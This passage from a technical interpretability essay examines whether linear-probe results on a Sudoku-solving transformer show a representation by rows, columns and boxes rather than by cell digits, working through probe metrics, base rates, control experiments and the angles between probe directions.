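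A trained probe can do much better, because it isn't tied to the placement's direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction in which a network writes a feature from the direction in which a probe reads it. Only the reading direction has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' writing directions. With random writing directions and least-squares reading weights, the signal is about 576/729 = 0.79 and the typical interference falls to about 0.08, so errors become very rare.

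General theorems don't settle the question for a network this small. Garg and colleagues show that if linear readings must work for every set of k active features, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with k², but their lower bound doesn't cover a case with as few as 729 features and as many as 25 active. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that the readings work for a typical input, and finds that it's enough for the number of dimensions to grow in proportion to k·log m, where m is the number of features. For 729 features and 576 dimensions, Vompa's formula guarantees correct readings, with 95% probability, for only about seven active features. But the formula gives a sufficient condition and is deliberately cautious, so it doesn't rule out correct readings with 25.

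Unit presence was also easier to read than cell digits in the Sudoku model, which crowding would not produce. If interference between 729 random directions were the problem, unit presence should be harder to read, because a probe that builds it from nine cell readings adds up the interference in all nine. Its typical error would be about three times that of a single cell reading.

### A cell code that hides unit presence

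A network could also store the cell digits compactly without interference between cells. It could represent the digits 1 to 9 as points spaced evenly around a circle. Two numbers would give a digit's position on the circle, and a third would mark whether the cell is filled, so the whole board would take 3 × 81 = 243 numbers. A straight line can separate any one of the nine points from the other eight, so linear probes could read every cell digit perfectly.

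A linear probe couldn't read from the digits' positions on the circle whether a row, column or box contains a given digit. The positions of 1, 4 and 7 are a third of a circle apart, so they sum to zero as vectors, and so do those of 2, 5 and 8. We can place 1, 4 and 7 in three cells of row 1 and rotate them to make three boards in which each digit visits each cell once. Their positions then cancel out of the probe's average score over the three boards, so using 2, 5 and 8 in the same cells gives the same average. But a probe for "row 1 has a 1" would have to score the first three boards above its threshold and the other three below it, which is impossible if the averages are equal.

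Unit presence therefore follows from cell digits only if the nine readings are values that can be added up, as they are in the additive code. It is not enough for a classifier to be able to separate the cell digits.

### What the probe scores can distinguish

The table lists what linear probes should be able to read under four possible codes, assuming enough training data and little noise.

| Code in the activations | Filled cells | Cell digits | Candidates | Unit presence |
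| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive cell digits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cell digits on circles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unit presence only | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Unit presence and filled cells | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The Sudoku results match the last row. The perfect scores for candidates and unit presence are evidence against the circle code, but an additive cell code would also produce them. Only the cell-digit column distinguishes an additive cell code from a unit code. Kniazev and Fijalkow explain the gap between their candidate and cell-digit probes by saying that candidates follow from unit presence while cell digits don't. That is correct, but it explains the gap only if we assume that the network lacks an additive code for cell digits.

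So much of the case for units rests on a probe that failed, and a probe can fail for duller reasons, such as too few training examples. This is why the angles between probe directions matter as a second kind of evidence. Write a(c,d) for the vector that a placement adds to the activations. In the code of the last row, this vector is a sum of shared parts:

a(c,d) = g(row,d) + g(column,d) + g(box,d) + h(c),

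where each g belongs to one unit and one digit, and h(c) only marks the cell as filled. Boards A and B then produce identical activations. If a(c,d) also has a part of its own, specific to that cell and digit, the activations differ and a probe might read the cell digit. The two codes are therefore the ends of a range, and a network could be anywhere in between.

Even at the unit end, there is more than one way to describe the activations. The activations for a board with 25 clues can be written as a sum of 25 placement vectors, or equally as a sum of 75 unit vectors plus the filled-cell markers. The first description needs a longer list of possible features, and the second uses more features at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if the features of an efficient description combine freely enough, any efficient alternative with a shorter list must use at least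 twice as many features on some inputs.

### Running the check on another task

The same check works for any task with parts and constraint units. It involves writing down the indicators for the parts, expressing each unit label as a sum of them, and looking for two legal states that have the same sums but different parts. The rank of the matrix of sums shows how much information the unit description leaves out. If the unit description leaves out nothing, linear probes can't distinguish the two descriptions.

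Graph colouring is a case where this happens. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two joined points have the same colour. Each link is a constraint unit with two parts. Take three points A, B and C, all joined to each other. Let y(A) be 1 if A is red, and let u(AB) be 1 if either end of the link AB is red. Then

y(A) = ½ · (u(AB) + u(AC) − u(BC)),

and similarly for B and C. Any linear code for the points is also a linear code for the links, and the reverse holds too. A researcher who found perfect link probes here would have learned nothing about whether the network works with links or points.

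Four points joined in a ring do allow a counterexample. Red at A and C gives the same link labels as red at B and D, because every link has one red end in both cases. But this is the only pair of legal states with the same link labels for red, so the ring is still a weak test.

A 4 × 4 Latin square, a Sudoku without boxes, works much better. Each symbol has 16 cell indicators, but the four rows and four columns give only seven independent sums. Many pairs of boards therefore share the same unit presence, so probes for cells and probes for units can give different results.

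## Comparing probe accuracy between cells and constraint units

The Sudoku study's main evidence for constraint units is a comparison of probe scores. In the model's middle layers, probes for unit presence score 1.0, while probes for cell digits level off at about 0.8. But the two kinds of probe use different scoring rules and different amounts of data, and the cell-digit probes could score about 0.8 even if the network encoded no cell digits. Judging how strongly the gap supports constraint units requires some arithmetic, as well as control experiments that the study doesn't include.

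### The scores by layer

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, all three families of probes read the same activations, from the [clues_end] token.

The score for the 81 cell-digit probes is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the highest-ranked digit is correct. It reaches its peak of about 0.8 after layer 4 and stays there through layer 7.

For the 729 candidate probes, an exact match requires all nine answers for a cell to be right. These probes have an exact-match score of 1.0 in layers 4 to 6, and the 243 unit-presence probes reach the same score from the middle layers on.

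Kniazev and Fijalkow also use squared error and AUC. Squared error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1), averaged over labels, so 0 is perfect. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Probes | Main score, middle layers | Squared error | AUC |
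| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell digit | About 0.8 (top-1) | About 0.03 | Slightly below 1 |
| Candidate | 1.0 (exact match over a cell) | Close to 0 | About 1 |
| Unit presence | 1.0 (exact match) | Close to 0 | About 1 |

In an earlier round of the work, Kniazev put the AUC for cell digits at 0.983 and the squared error at 0.032 at best.

The candidate probes get much less accurate at layer 8, but the unit-presence probes don't. This seems odd at first, because a candidate probe could add up three presence readings.

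The sum only works if the readings have steady values, though. Suppose a presence probe's score, before conversion to a probability, ranges from 1 to 9 when a digit is present and from −9 to −1 when it is absent. The probe is always right, but two strongly absent readings and one present reading can add up to −17, while three weakly absent readings can add up to −3. No threshold on the sum then separates candidates from the rest. Something like this may happen at layer 8, where the naked-single neurons add large vectors that favour particular cells, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

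The study also defines exact match for unit presence in two ways. The caption of the accuracy plot defines it as getting all nine digits right for one unit, while the text defines it as getting one digit right across all 27 units. The middle layers' scores of 1.0 mean the same thing under either definition, but the meaning of lower scores, such as those of the early layers, depends on which one was used.

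### Why the scores are not on one scale

Exact match is a strict measure. If each label is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, nine labels are all right 91% of the time, and 27 labels only 76%. A score that rounds to 1.00 over 27 labels therefore requires each label to be right about 99.98% of the time.

Exact match can also make a gradual improvement look like a jump. If accuracy per label rises from 95% to 99.9% between two layers, exact match over 27 labels rises from 25% to 97%. Kniazev and Fijalkow infer a "sharp phase transition" at layer 4 from exact match, so some of the sharpness may come from the metric.

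Top-1 accuracy on a cell's digit is a kind of exact match. The digit can be written as nine yes-or-no labels, exactly one of which is yes, so a probe that picks the right digit gets all nine labels right. The top-1 accuracy of 0.8 therefore compares fairly directly with the candidate probes' 1.0. If anything, the candidate probes have the harder scoring rule, because they aren't given the number of yes labels in advance.

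The cell-digit probes look much better when accuracy is measured per label. A wrong choice makes two of the nine labels wrong, so 80% top-1 accuracy is equivalent to 95.6% per-label accuracy. But always answering no would score 88.9%, because eight of the nine labels are no.

These base rates differ between the families and depend on the number of clues. According to OpenML's *3-million-Sudoku-puzzles-with-ratings* (2022), a copy of the public puzzle collection behind the model, the puzzles have 19 to 31 clues, with a mean of 24. About 30% of cells are therefore filled when the probes read the board. Each filled cell puts one digit into one row, so about 30% of the unit-presence labels are also yes. A probe that always answered "absent" would get about 70% of these labels right, but it would get every label right only for the roughly 3% of units that have no clues.

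The candidate labels are more balanced. Kniazev found that a digit is a candidate in about 40% of cases at the start of a puzzle. A probe that always answered no would therefore get about 60% of individual labels right, but it would never get every label right for an empty cell, because the digit that belongs there is always a candidate.

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common positive examples are, which makes it the fairest of the reported measures for comparing families. But a probe with an AUC near 1 can still make many errors. An AUC of 0.983 means the probe ranks 1.7% of random positive-negative pairs in the wrong order. To predict a cell's digit correctly, the probe has to score the right digit above eight others. If each of the eight had an independent 1.7% chance of scoring higher than the right digit, the right digit would come first only about 87% of the time.

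### How many boards each probe learns from

Each unit-presence probe trains on all 5,120 boards, since a digit is either in a given row or not. A cell-digit probe can use only the boards that have a clue in its cell. Each board has clues in 24 of its 81 cells, so each cell-digit probe has about 1,500 labelled training boards, or roughly 170 for each digit, and about 380 labelled test boards.

This assumes that the probes skip empty cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't state this outright, but the probes have no class for an empty cell.

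The cell-digit probes also have more parameters to fit. A nine-class probe has nine sets of 577 parameters, or 5,193 in total, so the lower-scoring probes had nine times as many parameters and about a third of the data. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the training boards or describe any regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise. Either detail would help show whether the cell-digit probes had too little data.

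A perfect score on the 1,280 test boards implies that a probe's true error rate is below about 0.23%, with 95% confidence.

### What a network without cell digits would score

A probe can often guess a cell's digit from unit presence alone, by picking the digit with the highest total over the cell's row, column and box. This rule is about 79% accurate for 25 randomly placed clues, according to the earlier calculation, and all its errors come from ties. It is about 81% accurate for 24 clues, the collection's mean.

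A shorter calculation gives a misleadingly high answer. Start from Kniazev's candidate rate of 40% and treat the row, column and box as independent. If q is the chance that a digit is present in any one of them, then

(1 − q)³ = 0.4, so q ≈ 0.26 and q³ ≈ 0.018.

With eight other digits, about 14% of filled cells would have a tie. The probe would get half of those wrong, for an accuracy of about 93%. A measured accuracy of 80% would then look like a real shortfall.

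The mistake is assuming independence. Suppose R3C5 holds 9 and the 4 in row 3 is at R3C6. If R3C6 is a clue, it puts a 4 in both row 3 and the top middle box, so a tie needs only one more clue, the 4 in column 5. With 24 clues, such overlaps raise the average chance that a given digit ties from about 2% to about 5%, and about 36% of filled cells have at least one tie.

The same arithmetic predicts the probe's squared error and AUC. If the probe splits its probability evenly among tied digits, its squared error is about 0.021. Its AUC is about 0.97 if we rank examples by the raw total, or about 0.99 if we rank them by the resulting probability.

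| Measure for cell digits | Expected from unit presence alone | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 accuracy | About 0.81 | About 0.80 |
| Squared error | About 0.021 | About 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.983 |

This arithmetic is rough, partly because real clues are not scattered at random. The generator has to leave a puzzle with one solution. A trained probe could also do better than the simple rule by using the other units on the board, since presence values for neighbouring rows and columns sometimes reveal where a digit must be. Still, all the reported numbers are possible without the network encoding cell digits separately.

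Only the squared error doesn't match well. It would be about 0.042 if the probe always put all its probability on one of the tied digits, so the measured 0.03 is between the values for an even split and complete confidence. Probes trained on too few examples are often overconfident in this way, so this is weak evidence that lack of data contributed to the cell-digit result.

Two explanations remain for the 0.8. The network may encode unit presence and little else about the digits, in which case the probes are near their maximum accuracy. Or it may encode cell digits that the probes would decode well with more data. The close match with the tie calculation fits the first explanation but can't rule out the second, because a shortage of data could produce almost any score.

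### Controls for the high scores

Much of the thinking about probe controls comes from research on language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, as researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length from a layer's activations. High scores were easy to get, and it was often unclear how much of a score was due to the network and how much to the probe.

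The most common control is an untrained copy of the network, which the Othello and chess studies used as a baseline. Probes on it can score above chance because random weights still mix the clues into the activations at the last position, and a linear probe can sometimes recover them.

Linear probes read unit presence more accurately than cell digits in the trained Sudoku model, although random mixing should produce the opposite result. If probes trained on the same amount of data from an untrained copy read cell digits more accurately, training would be the likely reason for the difference.

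Another control is to shuffle the labels among the boards and train the probe again. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the boards, so accuracy on the test boards should drop to the base rate, about 70% per label for unit presence. A higher score would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as the same puzzles appearing in both the training and test sets. Accuracy has to be measured on the test boards because a linear classifier with 577 adjustable numbers can usually fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels on up to about 1,150 boards, so a good score on a small training set would mean very little.

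Hewitt and Liang (2019) took this further in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label, though this would still help on new sentences that used the same words. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A hypothetical probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 95% on the control task would have a selectivity of only two points, so its success would be poor evidence that the network organises words by the real property.

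Boards in the Sudoku experiment don't repeat, so a random label for each board would be impossible to learn. A suitable control task has to be built from placements, which do repeat, and random groups of cells are a natural way to do this.

### Random groups of nine cells

A row is a group of nine cells in which each digit must appear exactly once. To build the control, the researcher picks nine cells at random, keeps the same group for all boards, and trains a probe to predict whether a given digit is anywhere in it. Like unit presence, this label concerns nine cells and is defined on every board. About 27% of its values are yes, compared with 30% for a real unit. The rates differ only because a digit can appear twice in a random group, or not at all even in the finished grid.

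Comparing real units with random groups of nine cells tests the claim about constraint units more directly than the cell-digit probes do. Under an additive cell code, a probe can sum the readings for any nine cells, so random groups would be as easy to read as rows. Under a unit code, a probe can only partly recover other groupings. The gap in accuracy between real units and random groups would be a form of selectivity for constraint units.

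It also avoids unequal data, since the real and random groups both have labels on all 5,120 boards. Even a modest gap in probe accuracy between them would be informative.

Random cells are scattered across the grid, while rows and boxes are compact, so a variant could use shifted boxes, such as the nine cells in rows 2 to 4 and columns 2 to 4. These have the same shape as real boxes, but no rule requires them to contain nine different digits. If the probes were much more accurate on real boxes than on shifted ones, the network would be grouping cells by the rules rather than by their closeness on the grid.

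Whether a digit is present in one of these groups would be partly predictable even if the model represented only the units. For example, if none of the three rows that a shifted box crosses contains a 9, the shifted box can't contain one either. The fair comparison is therefore with a probe that receives the true unit-presence values.

### Controls for the low score

The simplest way to investigate why the cell-digit probes failed is to plot a learning curve. The researcher trains the same probe on 640 boards, then 1,280, 2,560 and so on, and plots its accuracy on the same test boards. If accuracy is still rising at 5,120 boards, the 0.8 is partly a result of too little training data. If accuracy leveled off well before that, 0.8 is probably close to the best a linear probe can do.

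The study could easily use more boards, since it sets aside 150,000 test puzzles and uses only 6,400 of them for the probes. With 50,000 training boards, each cell-digit probe would have about 15,000 labelled examples, ten times as many as before.

Training a probe on the true presence values would replace the tie calculation with a measurement. The probe's inputs would be the 243 correct values for unit presence and 81 values marking which cells are filled, all taken from the board instead of the network's activations. It would learn to predict the digit in each filled cell. If it also reached about 80% on the real puzzles, the network's cell-digit score would not be evidence that the network represents anything beyond those values.

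The next step would be to give a probe both the true values and the activations. Any improvement over a probe given only the true values would come from information about cell digits that unit presence doesn't supply. This is a better test than comparing two separate scores, because two probes can both be right 80% of the time but on different cells. It needs enough data to keep the probe from overfitting to the extra 576 inputs.

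A positive control would test how well the probes detect cell digits that are known to be present. The researcher could make artificial activations by giving each of the 729 placements a random vector of 576 numbers and summing the vectors for the clues on each board. These activations contain cell digits by construction. If the nine-class probes reached only 80% on them with 1,500 labelled boards, a score of 80% on the real network could not show that cell digits were missing.

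Nonlinear probes test whether the activations encode the information in a nonlinear form, as was the case for black and white discs in Othello. But if the activations encoded only which digits each unit contains and which cells are filled, two boards that differ only by a swap of digits within the same units would have identical activations. No probe could tell them apart, so a nonlinear probe would have the same accuracy ceiling.

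The table gives the expected results under two of the possible explanations for the 0.8.

| Control | Only unit presence and filled cells | Additive cell code, too few examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell-digit probe with many more boards | Levels off near the presence-only limit | Rises towards 100% |
| Nonlinear cell-digit probe with many boards | Levels off near the same limit | Rises towards 100% |
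| Presence in random groups | Clearly worse than for real units | About as good as for real units |
| Activations added to the true presence values | No improvement | Improvement that grows with more data |

The network could also use a mixed code, such as one that encodes unit presence strongly and cell digits weakly. The results would then fall in between and show how much of each it encodes.

### Measuring the effort with description length

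Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for this by treating probing as a problem of sending a message. The sender has the activations and the labels, the receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because labels it predicts with confidence take almost no bits to send. The message length also reflects how hard the probe is to learn.

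One way to compute the total is to send the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the property is easy to read, the probe becomes accurate after a few blocks and the rest of the message is short. If the probe needs thousands of boards to become accurate, the early blocks take many bits, even if it eventually makes no errors.

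Sending a cell's digit without a probe takes log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits, which comes to about 4,800 bits per cell for 1,500 labelled boards. A unit-presence label takes only 0.88 bits because "absent" is the more common answer, so 5,120 labels take about 4,500 bits. Dividing the number of bits needed without a probe by the number needed with one gives a compression ratio, which puts cell and unit probes on a common scale. Both should use the same number of labelled boards, because the bits needed to learn the probe make up a smaller share of a longer message.

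In the tie calculation, a reader who knew only unit presence would need about 0.4 more bits per filled cell to identify the digit, so unit presence would supply nearly seven-eighths of the 3.17 bits. Although accuracy is 80%, less than a fifth of the information is missing, because most errors are choices between two remaining digits, which one bit would settle.

Description length would show whether the probes learned rows, columns and boxes from fewer boards than random groups. This would be useful if probes for both kinds of group reached the same accuracy with enough data. But description length can't separate an additive cell code from a unit code without the other controls, because a probe can read whether a digit is present in a unit from either code.

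### Should a probe be simple?

Selectivity and description length both penalise probes that learn much of the task themselves. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple probes. They argued that researchers who want to measure how much information a representation contains about a property should use the best probe they can find, because a weaker one underestimates that information.

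They also drew a surprising conclusion from the objection. A network's activations are computed from its input, so they can't contain more information about a property than the input does, and they contain exactly as much if no two inputs produce the same activations. By this measure, training a network on language adds no information about grammar that wasn't already in the sentence.

A valid Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so the clues determine every digit in the finished grid. A sufficiently powerful probe could read the clues from an untrained network's activations and solve the puzzle itself. Its success would show that the activations contained the information needed to find the solution, but not that the network had solved the puzzle.

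The usual reply is that the question is how easily the rest of the network can access the information. Later layers can do only a limited amount of further computation. A neuron, much like a linear probe, starts from a weighted sum of the residual stream, so a single neuron could detect in one step a property that a linear probe can read.

The reply justifies an interest in linear probes, but they don't mark exactly what the next layer can use. The thousands of neurons in each MLP block can together compute many nonlinear functions, so the next layer could still use a property that takes a small nonlinear probe to decode. The linear probe's success with unit presence shows that this property is easily accessible, while its failure with cell digits shows only that the digits aren't linearly decodable, provided the probe had enough data.

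It seems best to report results for probes of several sizes, including which is the simplest that works. Pimentel and colleagues are right that stronger probes better measure how much information is present, so a researcher who wants to claim that something is absent should try hard to find it with one. But a simple probe is more relevant to a claim about how the network organises that information.

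### What the Sudoku study checked

Kniazev and Fijalkow report none of the controls above, but they compare the same probes across layers, which partly substitutes for them. The unit-presence probes use the same boards and the same number of weights at every layer, yet they reach perfect scores only around layer 4. So the perfect scores can't come from the probes and the number of boards alone. This is weaker evidence than a test on an untrained network, because training has also shaped the early layers, and they may hold the information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read.

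They also applied the probes trained at [clues_end] to later points in the solving trace without retraining them. Exact match fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up, while the AUC stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4 to 7. They attribute the fall in exact match to a change in the base rate. Few digits are present in each unit at the start, but nearly all are by the end, so the probes' fixed biases no longer suit the data.

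The AUC shows that the probes still rank present digits above absent ones, but a change in the base rate can't be the whole explanation. A fixed probe gives the same output for the same activations however common each label is, so if present and absent digits had kept the scores they had at [clues_end], the old threshold would still work. The activations must have moved along the probe directions as the puzzle progressed. At layer 8 the squared error approaches 1.0 near the end, so the probes assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer for almost every label.

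One possible cause is that attention takes weighted averages. As a trace gets longer, each placement may receive a smaller share of the attention, so a present digit pushes the activations less far along its direction. Its score could then fall below the old threshold while staying above the scores for absent digits. The random-walk networks similarly encoded average displacement instead of the total. A researcher could test this explanation by plotting the raw scores for present and absent digits against the number of placements and checking whether the scores for present digits shrink.

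## Reading the geometry of the probe directions

An accuracy score describes a single probe. Comparing the directions of several probes can show whether they rely on the same parts of the activations. In Sudoku, this comparison can help distinguish an additive cell code from a unit code, because both allow perfect candidate probes but imply different angles between those probes.

The usual way to compare two probe directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of the probes' weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

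### The angles between candidate probes

Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the directions of the 81 candidate probes for a single digit at layer 6. The cosine between two cells' probes averaged nearly 0 when the cells share no constraint unit, about 0.33 when they share one, and about 0.65 when they share two. They concluded that the model combines features that belong to units rather than keeping 81 isolated candidate sets.

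A unit code would give almost exactly these figures. Suppose the activations have a direction g(S,d) for each unit S and digit d, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A digit is a candidate when all three of the cell's units lack it, so the candidate probe points along

w(c,d) = −g(row,d) − g(column,d) − g(box,d),

which has a squared length of 3. Two cells that share only a row have one of these three terms in common, so their cosine is 1/3. Cells that share a row and a box have two terms in common and a cosine of 2/3, and cells with no common unit have a cosine of 0.

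Suppose instead that the activations have a separate direction for each placement, again of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A probe could add up the readings for the cells in a cell's row, column and box. The cell itself gets a weight of 3 because it is in all three units. The four cells that share both its box and its row or column get a weight of 2, and the other 16 cells in its units get 1. The squared length is 9 + 4 × 4 + 16 = 41.

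To find the dot product for two cells, we count the cells that each unit of one shares with each unit of the other, then add the counts. If the two cells share only a row, that row overlaps with itself in nine cells, with each of the two boxes in three, and with each of the two columns in one. The total is 9 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 17, so the cosine is 17/41, or 0.41. The same method gives cosines of 32/41 for a shared row and box, 23/41 for a shared box only, and 8/41 for cells in the same stack with no common unit.

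A probe could also read candidates from a cell code by giving equal weight to each of the cell's 20 *peers*, the other cells in its row, column and box. A digit is a candidate if it is in none of them. One copy in any peer rules it out, so a probe with a penalty on large weights gains little by counting some peers twice. If the weights are equal, the cosine between the probe directions for two cells is the number of peers they share divided by 20.

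The table compares the three predictions with the averages that Kniazev and Fijalkow report for two layers.

| What the two cells share | Unit code | Cell code, units added up | Cell code, equal weights | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row and box | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Column and box | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Row only | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
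| Column only | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Box only | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Stack, but no unit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Band, but no unit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| None of these | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

The headline average cosines of 0.33 and 0.65 don't distinguish a unit code from a cell code with equal weights, which gives 0.35 and 0.65. Pairs that share only a stack or a band do distinguish them. At layer 6, their cosines are 0.05 and 0.06, much closer to the unit code's 0 than to the cell code's 0.20 or 0.30.

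These two cosines are small but probably not just noise, because each digit has 486 pairs of each kind and the standard deviation across pairs is about 0.014. A weak cell-specific part in the code could produce the overlap, but it should also make the cosine for unrelated cells slightly positive, and that cosine is slightly negative.

The layer 3 directions are closer to the cell code with units added up. Averaging rows with columns and bands with stacks gives cosines of 0.77, 0.35, 0.56 and 0.17, against predictions of 0.78, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.20. But neither code explains why cells that share a row and a box have a cosine of 0.89, while those that share a column and a box have only 0.65. The candidate probes don't reach perfect accuracy until layer 4, so their directions at layer 3 are less reliable evidence about the code.

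For cells that share only a stack, the average cosine falls fairly steadily after layer 3, from 0.24 to 0.11, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04 at layers 4 to 7. It then rises to 0.22 at layer 8, where the candidate probes lose accuracy. This pattern would make sense if the network gathered clues in the early layers and combined them into units by the middle ones.

### Filters and patterns

A probe's weights show how to extract a property from the activations, which can differ from how the network encodes it. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) discusses this problem for brain recordings. It distinguishes a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal, from a *pattern*, which describes how the signal appears in the measurements.

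A small example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose one activation is x₁ = s + n, where s is the signal and n is unrelated noise, and a second activation is x₂ = n. The best filter is (1, −1), since x₁ − x₂ = s. It gives the second activation a large weight even though that activation contains no signal. The pattern is (1, 0), because s affects only the first activation. For a single linear probe, we can compute the pattern from the filter as

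a = Cov(x)·w / Var(w·x),

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the activations.

Correlated labels cause a similar problem in Sudoku. Placing a 9 in row 3 removes 9 as a candidate from every other empty cell in that row at once. Even if a network kept 81 isolated candidate directions for the digit 9, all at right angles, the probe for one cell could use its neighbours' directions, because they help predict its label. The trained probes would then overlap, so the overlap alone is weaker evidence against isolated candidates than Kniazev and Fijalkow suggest.

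Converting every probe into a pattern wouldn't fully solve this. If row 3 has a 9, then so does one of the three boxes it crosses, so the pattern for the row would include some of the directions for those boxes. A better check is to create artificial activations from each possible code, train the same candidate probes on them, and compare the resulting cosines with the measured ones. An untrained copy of the network would be another useful baseline.

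The unembedding vectors are part of the network's own weights, so they offer some evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a probe. Kniazev and Fijalkow report a cosine of 0.2 for placement tokens that share a row and a digit, 0.37 for those that share a row, a box and a digit, and nearly 0 for unrelated ones. If each vector were a sum of perpendicular parts, the part for a row and digit would make up about a fifth of its squared length. This is less than the third found with the candidate probes, which makes sense because an output token must also identify one cell. Training gave related placements more similar output vectors, but this doesn't show how the network encodes the board at [clues_end].

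### Moving a probe to another layer

Another way to compare directions is to train a probe in one place and test it elsewhere without retraining. Kniazev and Fijalkow did this with all 243 unit-presence probes. Those trained on layers 4 to 7 had nearly perfect exact-match scores on one another's layers, while those trained on layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow infer that the unit-level world model first appears at layer 4 and stays stable through layer 7.

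We should expect some of this stability from the architecture. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a direction that layer 4 writes will still be there at layer 7 unless something cancels or obscures it. The transfer results show that the later layers leave these directions mostly unchanged, but not that each layer computes unit presence again.

The failure of the early probes is harder to interpret, because a probe can fail on another layer even if both layers contain the same information. If layer 4 rotated the directions, the old probe would fail even though a new one would work. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* makes the same point about brain activity, where a linear map can relate two sets of activity without the same decoder working on both. A shifted threshold could also sharply lower the exact-match score while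 leaving the directions unchanged, so it would help to report AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, for transfer between layers.

### Moving a probe along the solving trace

Along the solving trace, the unit-presence probes from [clues_end] lose their exact match but keep an AUC near 1.0. Even at layer 8, the AUC drops only to about 0.98 partway through. One possible cause, suggested in the previous section, is that attention averages over all placements, so each placement's contribution shrinks as the grid fills.

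A numerical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a board has 24 clues, and a presence probe scores 6 when its digit is present and −6 when it is absent. With N placements on the board, a present digit then scores

−6 + 12 × 24/N,

while an absent digit still scores −6.

After 30 more placements, N is 54 and a present digit scores about −0.7. With the old threshold of 0, the probe now classifies every digit as absent, so exact match is zero for any unit that contains a digit. Every present digit still scores higher than every absent one, so the AUC is 1. On a full grid, present digits score about −2.4, which the probe converts into an 8% probability of being present. The squared error is then about 0.85, near the study's result at layer 8. A threshold of −4 would have worked at every stage.

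The example assumes a particular cause for the change in scores, but the remedy is the same for any cause. A researcher can keep each probe's direction fixed, refit only its bias at each stage, and measure exact match again. If exact match returns to 1.0, the network still encodes unit presence along the same directions.

### Generalising across conditions

Neuroscientists have a related test called cross-condition generalisation, which Bernardi and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates it with red and blue triangles and circles. A researcher trains a linear decoder to tell triangles from circles using only the red shapes, then tests it on the blue ones. If the brain encodes shape and colour along separate directions, the representations of the four stimuli form a square and the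 decoder works on both colours. In other arrangements, the decoder may separate the red shapes perfectly but fail on the blue ones.

*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives a similar example with points on a ring. A classifier learns to separate top from bottom on the left side of the ring and is then tested on the right side. It does well if the ring lies flat in a plane, but less well if the ring bends into other dimensions.

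A score below chance can also be informative. In the hippocampus study, a classifier trained to tell whether a person was on the left or right of a screen scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey they had chosen to chase, and 0.32 on the prey they had not chosen. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels. The study attributes the 0.32 to an inverted axis, meaning that brain activity encoded the unchosen prey's position along a similar direction to the person's own, but with left and right reversed.

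The Sudoku experiment uses the stage of the solution as the condition. Using the 9's column instead would test the unit code more directly. A probe for "row 3 has a 9" would be trained only on boards where row 3 has no 9 or has it in columns 1 to 6, then tested on boards where the 9 is in columns 7 to 9. Under an additive cell code, the probe would never have learned weights for a 9 in those columns, so it should usually predict that the 9 is absent. Under a unit code, the direction for row 3 and digit 9 would be the same wherever the 9 is, so the probe should still work.

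### Why random features pass a probe test

Random feature maps raise a more general doubt about linear probes. They turn an input into many numbers, called features, using random weights that stay fixed. One such feature is cos(w·z + b), where z is the input and w and b are random. A weighted sum of many such features can approximate almost any smooth function, and only the weights of the sum need fitting, which is what a linear probe does.

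Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use this classical result to argue that high probe accuracy is weak evidence about how a network organises its inputs. They call the properties that generate the data *latents*, such as the positions of objects in an image. Suppose that we can write each latent as a weighted average over all possible random features. Then a sample of d features gives an estimate of that average, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. They show that

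d = k·K²·R² / (ε·δ)

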